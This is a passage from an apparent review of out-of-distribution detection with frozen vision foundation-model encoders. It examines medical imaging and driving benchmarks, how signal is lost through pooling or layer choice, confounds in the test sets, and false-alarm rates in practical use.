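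Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, caution that the benefit of intermediate layers may depend on whether the shift is semantic or covariate. Rai and colleagues found large differences between shifts when they applied the method to medical models. With UniMedCLIP, early layers were the most informative for the tissue images of MIDOG and middle layers for brain scans, so the last layer was not the best in either test.

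They also found that the entropy rule was unstable with few ID images. On one brain test, changing the number of histogram bins lowered AUROC by up to 19 points. Their version averages the entropy over histograms with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins. The table gives AUROCs in per cent.

| Model and test | Shift | Last layer only | Layers chosen with one histogram | Layers chosen with five histograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
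| UniMedCLIP, MIDOG | Near | 50.5 | 29.1 | 54.6 |
| UniMedCLIP, MIDOG | Far | 84.3 | 97.1 | 97.4 |
| UniMedCLIP, brain | Near | 55.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| UniMedCLIP, brain | Far | 8.6 | 97.7 | 99.2 |
| BiomedCLIP, MIDOG | Near | 52.7 | 32.1 | 36.4 |
| BiomedCLIP, MIDOG | Far | 46.3 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| BiomedCLIP, brain | Near | 90.4 | 50.0 | 97.3 |
| BiomedCLIP, brain | Far | 49.0 | 60.7 | 100.0 |

The five-histogram version improved detection of every far shift, in three cases from below 50% to above 99%. In those three cases, therefore, the features contained the signal and the original scoring lost it. Detecting the near brain shift is less impressive than it looks, because the shift consists of CT scans sent to a model that expects MRI, and the two are easy to tell apart.

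On MIDOG's near shifts, choosing layers raised the AUROC by only four points with UniMedCLIP, and the detector still accepted 94% of OOD images. With BiomedCLIP, choosing layers lowered the AUROC by 16 points. An AUROC as low as 29% suggests that some layers do contain the signal, because it means that the selected layers separate the images but rank them in the wrong order. Islam and colleagues' Mahalanobis distance also detected far more signal than MCM in these models' image features, though part of it may come from scanners and stains. MCM evidently fails on these shifts whichever layers it uses.

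### Signal lost in the average

Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) locate the loss more narrowly than the title of their paper, *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, suggests. Besides its patch vectors, a vision transformer usually produces a class token, a vector that summarises the whole image. Most whole-image detectors use the class token or the average of all the patch vectors. The researchers compared both with the average for only those patches that overlap a lesion. All three come from the same run of the same frozen encoder.

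The test used X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around calcifications, nodules and masses. For each kind of vector, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise the lesion. The AUROCs are in per cent, with the whole-image summary first and the lesion patches second. MedSigLIP, a medical vision-language model, has a similar summary vector in place of a class token.

| Encoder | Calcification | Nodule | Mass |
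|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 80.1 → 94.6 | 83.6 → 96.4 | 86.2 → 99.1 |
| DINOv2 | 65.8 → 92.8 | 72.4 → 90.0 | 56.2 → 94.8 |
| DINOv3 | 80.5 → 92.4 | 75.6 → 92.1 | 70.2 → 96.4 |
| BiomedCLIP | 69.0 → 90.0 | 68.8 → 89.9 | 74.6 → 95.9 |
| MedSigLIP | 81.1 → 97.5 | 80.5 → 95.5 | 76.6 → 97.7 |

Averaging all the patches did about as well as using the summary vector. A typical calcification covers only 0.07% of the X-ray, and Muthyala and colleagues attribute the result to dilution, which also makes a distant crate hard to detect in a whole-frame vector.

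The gap in the table probably overstates the loss. The classifier for lesion patches had to distinguish lesions from random regions of the same size in other X-rays. Some of those regions may lie outside the lungs, so the classifier may have succeeded partly by recognising the location, which the whole-image classifier could not do.

A second experiment inserted small artificial marks into nearly half a million X-rays. For the smallest blurs, 4 pixels wide, the class token scored 50% and the local patches over 99%. The second figure is hard to believe because BiomedCLIP shrinks each 1,024-pixel X-ray to 224 pixels, which leaves less than one pixel of the blur. When Muthyala and colleagues inserted 4-pixel marks after resizing, making them larger relative to the image, neither vector revealed them. For 16- and 32-pixel marks, this more careful test gave AUROCs of 69% to 99% for local patches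 and 51% to 90% for the whole image. These results support the same conclusion, but the gap between local patches and the whole image is smaller.

A clinic can't use the local average directly, because it would have to know where the lesion is. It could instead score every patch and flag the X-ray if any patch looks unusual, much as the road detectors do. But RAD-DINO divides an X-ray into 37 × 37 = 1,369 patches, and each one could cause a false alarm. If the patch scores were independent, flagging only 5% of normal X-rays would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 27,000 per patch. Neighbouring patches resemble each other, so the actual requirement is less strict, but a faint nodule would still have to look more unusual than every patch in 95% of normal X-rays.

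### Glaucoma and the evidence for absence

CANDOR, the comparison of nearest neighbours described earlier, provides the best evidence on glaucoma. It also shows that unequal group sizes can easily make a signal look absent. Images without a given disease far outnumber images with it, so the closest match usually comes from the larger group by chance. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues searched all available chest X-rays, between 73% and 93% of diseased images lay closer to images without the disease than to others with it, depending on the encoder. The median rate was even higher, at 99.6%, after they shuffled the labels at random, so the original rates do not show that the features lack the signal. The much lower rates given earlier for chest X-rays come from comparing groups of equal size.

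For glaucoma, the rates stay near 50%, the level of chance, even with equal groups:

| Encoder | Retinopathy | Glaucoma |
|---|---|---|
| FLAIR | 9.9% | 43.1% |
| RETFound | 18.7% | 48.1% |
| DINOv2 | 16.6% | 52.3% |
| CLIP | 16.8% | 49.3% |
| Untrained network | 24.4% | 46.1% |

FLAIR's features group eyes with retinopathy together but largely mix eyes with glaucoma among the others, even though its training set included glaucoma. An untrained network did better on glaucoma than most of the trained encoders. However, linear classifiers trained on labelled glaucoma images reached AUROCs of 64% to 72% on the trained encoders' features, compared with 59% on the untrained network's.

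The signal that a linear classifier can use is therefore present but weak, and label-free detectors are unlikely to do well on such features. But a non-linear classifier might extract more, and the loss could again come from pooling. Glaucoma shows mainly at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the disc covers a small part of a retinal photograph. Unlike a lung nodule, the disc is in every image and easy to find. An encoder run on a crop of the disc might do much better, but CANDOR's glaucoma test uses whole photographs.

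*MediConfusion* (Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues, 2024) points to a loss that is specific to one encoder. It searched about 80,000 radiology images for pairs that BiomedCLIP encodes almost alike and DINOv2 does not, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in BiomedCLIP's features and at most 0.75 in DINOv2's. The pairs look clearly different to radiologists. Both images in a pair share a question, but the correct answer differs between them. The benchmark had 352 questions after a radiologist reviewed them. Most of the multimodal chatbots tested got both answers in a pair right less often than random guessing would.

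The chatbots' errors are weak evidence about BiomedCLIP's features, since many of the models use other encoders and the fault may lie in their language component. The similarities are more relevant. Sepehri and colleagues infer that BiomedCLIP probably lost visual information, but a cosine of 0.9 doesn't prove it, because two unit vectors with that similarity are 0.45 apart. If ordinary scans hardly vary in the direction in which the two images differ, a Mahalanobis distance could separate them easily. MaRS gives extra weight to low-variance directions for the same reason. The pairs show that plain cosine similarity on BiomedCLIP's features can miss a large visual difference, but not how often this happens, because the search selected for it.

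### When robustness hides the shift

Some encoders may miss a shift because their features barely change with it. A pathology classifier benefits if a slide has the same features whatever stain the laboratory used, but a detector that should report a new stain needs features that change with the stain. If a new stain left the features completely unchanged, no score computed from them could reveal it.

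Foundation models make classifiers and driving systems more robust. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* trained tumour classifiers on slides from one hospital and tested them on slides stained at 74 institutions. Average accuracy across tumour types fell from 93% to 87% with TITAN's features but from 82% to 47% with an ordinary ResNet-50. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) trained driving policies in a simulator and then changed the weather, season, time of day and surroundings. Policies succeeded in 84% of cases with frozen DINO features and 86% with frozen CLIP features, compared with 57% for a similar policy without either.

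A classifier can be robust even if its encoder represents the weather. If some features describe the road and others describe the fog, a policy can drive well using only the road features while a monitor uses the fog features to raise an alarm. Robustness conflicts with detection only if training removes all information about the fog from the features.

CLIP's features seem to retain information about both how a photograph was processed and how it was taken. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, trained linear classifiers to predict these properties from the features of 47 frozen encoders. With some CLIP-type models, the classifiers identified the amount of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing with over 80% accuracy. Accuracy on these tasks was generally lowest with self-supervised encoders, the group DINOv2 belongs to. In another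 test, 70% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in CLIP's feature space came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not, compared with 54% in DINOv2's.

Ramos and colleagues suspect the difference comes from pretraining, because self-supervised training alters the training images much more strongly than CLIP-type training. Their experiments suggest this is the cause but don't isolate it.

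An encoder's training images also affect what it ignores. RAD-DINO and the DINOv2 model in the X-ray study have the same size and design, but RAD-DINO was trained on chest X-rays. Its class token was less sensitive than DINOv2's to a patch of simulated motion blur (54% against 61%) and much more sensitive to real lesions (see the table above). This suits a clinic that wants to detect disease and tolerate slight movement. The lesion result may be somewhat inflated, because RAD-DINO's pretraining may have included the same X-rays.

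When the features retain both kinds of change, a detector can report them separately. Das and colleagues used PROTON's two scores to sort unfamiliar images into new diseases, changes of appearance and unrelated photographs, with an average F1 of 70%. If an image matches a class name with high confidence but lies far from the prototypes, its appearance has likely changed, and the clinic can retake the image.

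DINOv2 may detect fog poorly because training removed the signal from its features. The camera results fit this hypothesis, and dilution is an unlikely alternative because fog affects most of the patches in a frame. But training on recoloured pictures can't be the whole explanation, because the original DINO learned from similar ones and missed only 9% of heavily fogged frames in tests by Keser and colleagues, compared with 70% for DINOv2.

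Researchers could settle the question by training a linear classifier on DINOv2's features to separate foggy from clear versions of some Cityscapes streets, then testing it on other streets. If it succeeded, the features would contain the signal and the density model would be missing it. If it did no better than chance, the fog would be missing from the features, at least in any form a linear classifier can use. Neither Keser and colleagues nor Ramos and colleagues report such a test.

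## What do the benchmark scores measure, and what would they mean in use?

Near-shift scores often reflect a change of scanner, hospital or street as well as the new disease or object, and sometimes they mostly reflect the change of setting. Even a detector whose score doesn't have this problem can raise many false alarms for each correct one in use, because unfamiliar images are rare in most clinics and on most roads.

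### A new cancer or a new scanner

The best method on MIDOG, OpenMIBOOD's benchmark of dividing cells, was the Mahalanobis distance over all layers, with an average near-OOD AUROC of 92%. Among the domains in this average, Gutbrod and colleagues report an AUROC of 99% for domain 6a, where the cancer type, species, scanner and institution all differ from the reference images, and 72% for domain 5, where only the cancer type differs.

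Comparing only these two domains is imperfect, because cells from a dog's tumour also differ more in content than cells from another human tumour. The remaining domains help to separate the two effects. The last column gives the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of the domain's images.

| Domains | Cancer | Equipment or staining | AUROC | ID images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
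| 1b, 1c | Same | Different | 98.6%, 99.8% | 4%, 1% |
| 5, 7 | Different | Same | 71.5%, 73.8% | 84%, 87% |
| 2, 3, 4, 6a, 6b | Different | Different | 99.0% to 99.7% | 1% to 2% |

The method detected images from a new scanner almost perfectly when the cancer stayed the same, and it made almost no difference if the cancer was also new. The 92% therefore mostly measures how well the method detects a change of equipment. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute this to the early layers, which represent edges, shapes and colours. They cite an earlier study of 3D scans in which simple scores based on image brightness did about as well as scores from deeper layers.

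The single-layer Mahalanobis distance doesn't have this split only because it detects both domains poorly, with 64% on domain 5 and 63% on domain 6a.

The published averages for frozen encoders may hide poor detection on some domains. Di Salvo and colleagues report an AUROC of 93% for MaRS when only the scanner changes and 83% averaged over the near shifts. If MaRS also reached 93% on the five near domains with different equipment, and all seven count equally, it averaged only 58% on domains 5 and 7. The fine-tuned network also averaged 58% there with the single-layer Mahalanobis distance. The 93% assumed for the five domains is a guess, and 88% would put the other two at 72%. Reporting each domain separately would settle the question.

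The other two OpenMIBOOD benchmarks have similar problems. In the brain benchmark, Gutbrod and colleagues removed the skull from the reference and stroke scans with the same software, but the tumour scans already had the skull removed when they obtained them. A detector could therefore recognise the tumour scans partly by their processing. In the surgery benchmark, all the reference videos come from one hospital, while the near-OOD videos come from separate collections. Gutbrod and colleagues did try to limit such differences, for example by cropping black borders and leaving out poor-quality stroke scans.

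Tests that take both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images from one collection avoid much of this. Their results range from 59% for MaRS on skin lesions to 93% for ZIO with TITAN on rare brain tumours.

### Obstacles on different streets

Driving tests can have the same weakness, because Lost and Found differs from Cityscapes in its streets as well as its obstacles. It probably also shows less traffic, since placing obstacles in front of moving cars would be dangerous. Suppose Keser and colleagues' best monitor, which flagged 84% of the Lost and Found images, also flagged 50% of images of the same streets without the obstacles. The obstacles would then account for only 34 of the 84 percentage points.

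Pixel-level detectors such as PixOOD largely avoid the problem because their tests compare the obstacle's pixels with other pixels from the same images, and an unfamiliar street raises the scores of both. Their results on Lost and Found are therefore better evidence that the features can reveal an obstacle, but they don't show how often a whole-frame monitor would detect one.

### Unknown classes from inside ImageNet

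*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) removes the difference between collections for everyday photographs by building its OOD set from mislabelled images in ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier project had re-examined all 50,000 validation images and failed to assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed these and kept the 655 that clearly show something outside the classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, but is labelled in ImageNet as an electric ray.

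Every detector did badly. With the largest DINOv3 encoder, kept frozen, and a linear classifier, the detector using the best of 21 scores accepted 64% of the unknown images. EVA02-L, a fine-tuned network and the most accurate classifier in the comparison, accepted 65%. It accepted 17% on NINCO, whose images come from outside ImageNet.

The shared source can't explain the whole gap. People once mistook these images for an ImageNet class, so they are unusually confusing, and more than half show a close relative of the labeled class. Not all unfamiliar images in a clinic will be this hard, though a rare disease that resembles a common one poses much the same problem.

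Faulty test sets can also make detectors look worse than they are, as with the overlap between ImageNet and Places. *In or Out?* (2023), the paper that introduced NINCO, found images of ImageNet classes in other older OOD sets too. In the comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues, EVA02-L, using the best-performing score for each set, accepted an average of 23% of the images in 11 older sets, but only 12% of a combined sample from which people had removed the ImageNet classes. The equivalent fault in an eye clinic's test set would be a photograph labelled only as glaucoma when the patient also has retinopathy.

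### What the encoder has already seen

An encoder's pretraining data may include the class that a test treats as unknown, which can raise scores considerably. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared 54 classifiers, using ImageNet as the ID set and ImageNet-OOD, which comes from the larger ImageNet-21k collection, as the unknown images. Among the most accurate classifiers, those pretrained on ImageNet-21k had a much higher AUROC than the others, although their accuracy on ImageNet was hardly any higher.

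Several of the medical and driving tests have a known or possible overlap with the models' pretraining data. DINOv2's pretraining data included Cityscapes and ACDC, FLAIR's included glaucoma images, and RAD-DINO's may have included the X-rays from the small-lesion test. UniMedCLIP's broad medical data may also overlap with its test images.

A good result is harder to interpret when the encoder's pretraining data included the diseases or objects it is tested on detecting, because the same encoder might do worse on ones absent from that data. Such overlap doesn't guarantee success, as DINOv2's results on real fog and FLAIR's on glaucoma show. Overlap is difficult to check for the original CLIP because OpenAI hasn't released the training images.

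Miyai and colleagues define OOD by the user's class names, so an image can count as OOD even if the encoder was trained on similar images. This makes sense when a retinopathy classifier is given an image of glaucoma, because it has no correct answer to give. But glaucoma is still not a good stand-in for a disease that nobody has seen before. A stricter test would use a disease or type of vehicle that first appeared after the encoder's training data were collected.

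### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that neither distance scores nor confidence scores measure whether an image comes from a different distribution. A distance score measures whether the image's features lie far from the reference features, and a confidence score measures whether the classifier's output clearly favors one class.

A classifier can be unsure about ID images and confident about OOD ones. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, which makes a classifier less confident about them even though they are ID. When Li and colleagues used only such pictures as the ID set, AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was around 60%. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, maximum softmax was high enough for an average of 66.5% of the OOD images to be accepted as ID.

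Distance-based detection can fail when unfamiliar images have features similar to those of the training images. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54%, because training didn't require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

Detection can also fail because the detector has no information about which differences matter. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose how many principal directions to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one OOD set made detection worse on others.

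The objection also applies to density models, because a model that describes ID data better can be worse at detecting OOD data. In Li and colleagues' example, ID values follow a normal distribution around 0 and OOD values follow one around 2, both with a variance of 1. A density model that describes the ID data perfectly has an AUROC of about 86%. A very poor model, centred far below zero, reaches 92% because it gives higher values higher novelty scores.

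In the same example, if the OOD values lay around −2 instead, the poor model would fall to 8%, while the correct one would stay at 86%. This suggests that the correct model is the safer choice when the OOD inputs aren't known in advance.

The objection about missing features is weaker for foundation models, because their pretraining covers far more than the ID classes. Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining helps but show that it isn't a complete solution. They trained a linear classifier on features from the largest DINOv2 model, using labelled examples of both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, and its AUROC was still more than five points short of perfect. A non-linear classifier might do better, so their claim that such errors are irreducible for any feature-based method is too strong.

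The objection about irrelevant differences applies fully to frozen encoders. If an encoder represents both the scanner and the cancer, its features don't indicate which one matters to the hospital. But no detector could determine this from the reference images alone, because every new image differs from them in some way and someone has to decide which differences count. Li and colleagues recognise this when they say that users ultimately define OOD.

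The best reply is therefore that users can supply some of the missing information. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this on their 655 images by giving vision-language models extra class names, as in the negative-label method described earlier. The table shows the share of unknown images accepted as normal.

| Extra names | Average of eight models | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 71.8% |
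| Words from a general dictionary | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Close relatives of each ID class, suggested by GPT | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the unknown classes | 13.8% | 6.0% |

With the correct names, the same frozen features were enough to find most of the unknown images. The last row shows a limit, not a usable detector. The row above it is realistic, and 20 suggested relatives per class helped substantially. A clinic could list the conditions that doctors most often confuse with its diagnoses, provided that its model can tell them apart.

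### Tuning, small samples and thresholds

Some results are too optimistic because researchers used OOD images to set up the detector. This affects the tuned methods in OpenMIBOOD, the best of Keser and colleagues' combinations, and VL4AD with extra names.

Krumpl and colleagues found that such tuning depends heavily on the OOD examples used. They learned layer weights for the all-layer Mahalanobis distance from one OOD dataset at a time. The weights favoured early layers on MIDOG, middle layers on the surgical videos and deeper layers on ImageNet. Even two near-OOD sets for ImageNet led to different weights. A hospital that tunes its detector on scans from another machine may therefore get one that mainly detects changes of scanner.

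Small test sets are a second weakness. If a detector accepts a share p of n OOD images, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). Ju and colleagues used 300 images for most shifts, so a measured FPR95 of 45% has a margin of about six percentage points either way. Differences of two or three points between methods could easily be due to chance.

The formula treats the threshold as fixed, which understates the uncertainty. On MIDOG, only about 13 of the 251 ID test images lie beyond the threshold that accepts 95%, and all 251 come from five slides. In the surgery benchmark, the 427 ID test frames come from a single operation, so unusual lighting in that operation could affect every score on the benchmark.

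To compute FPR95, researchers use the scores of the ID test images to set a threshold that accepts exactly 95% of them. A hospital has to set its threshold in advance from earlier images, and new patients' images may differ from those. If the threshold accepted only 90% of ID scans, the false alarm rate on those scans would double from 5% to 10%.

### One thousand scans

Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 scans, 10 of them OOD, and sets its detector's threshold to accept 95% of the 990 ID scans. The detector then raises about 50 false alarms, whatever its FPR95 is.

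| FPR95 | OOD scans caught, on average | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 of 10 | about 50 | 16% |
| 45% | 5.5 of 10 | about 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 1 of 10 | about 50 | 2% |
| Flagging 5% of scans at random | 0.5 of 10 | about 50 | 1% |

The middle case matches the Mahalanobis distance on Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's embolism scans, and the 90% case matches FLAIR with class names on new eye diseases. At 45%, a radiologist would check about 55 scans and find five or six of the ten OOD ones. That may be worth the effort, as long as nobody assumes the other 945 scans are safe, since four or five of them would still be OOD.

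If only one scan in 1,000 were OOD, about one alarm in 90 would be correct, and staff might start to ignore the alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but also catch fewer OOD scans, and FPR95 doesn't show how many fewer. Aiming to catch nearly all OOD images can be worse, because it can produce many more false alarms. On domain 5 of MIDOG, the all-layer Mahalanobis distance flagged 84% of ID images when set to catch 95% of images of the new cancer, which would mean about 830 false alarms here.

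Benchmarks give little sense of what share of alarms would be correct in use, because their OOD images usually outnumber the ID ones. Gutbrod and colleagues report that shifted datasets are on average 24 times as large as the ID test set on MIDOG and 59 times as large on the surgical videos. This ratio affects the share of correct alarms but not AUROC or FPR95.

A detector that reacts to differences in equipment could also produce far more than 50 false alarms. Suppose 200 of the 990 familiar scans came from a second scanner and the detector flagged them all. At an FPR95 of 45%, the share of alarms that were correct would fall from 10% to about 2%, even if the classifier worked well on scans from the second scanner.

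On the road, the number of images makes false alarms a bigger problem. Grounding DINO's larger encoder processed 16 frames per second in Keser and colleagues' test, or 57,600 per hour. A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary frames would wrongly flag 2,880 per hour. Many of these would merge into longer alarms because consecutive frames look alike, but a car couldn't brake for each alarm. Accepting 99.99% would leave about six false alarms per hour, but the published FPR95 figures don't measure how many obstacles the monitor would still catch at that threshold.
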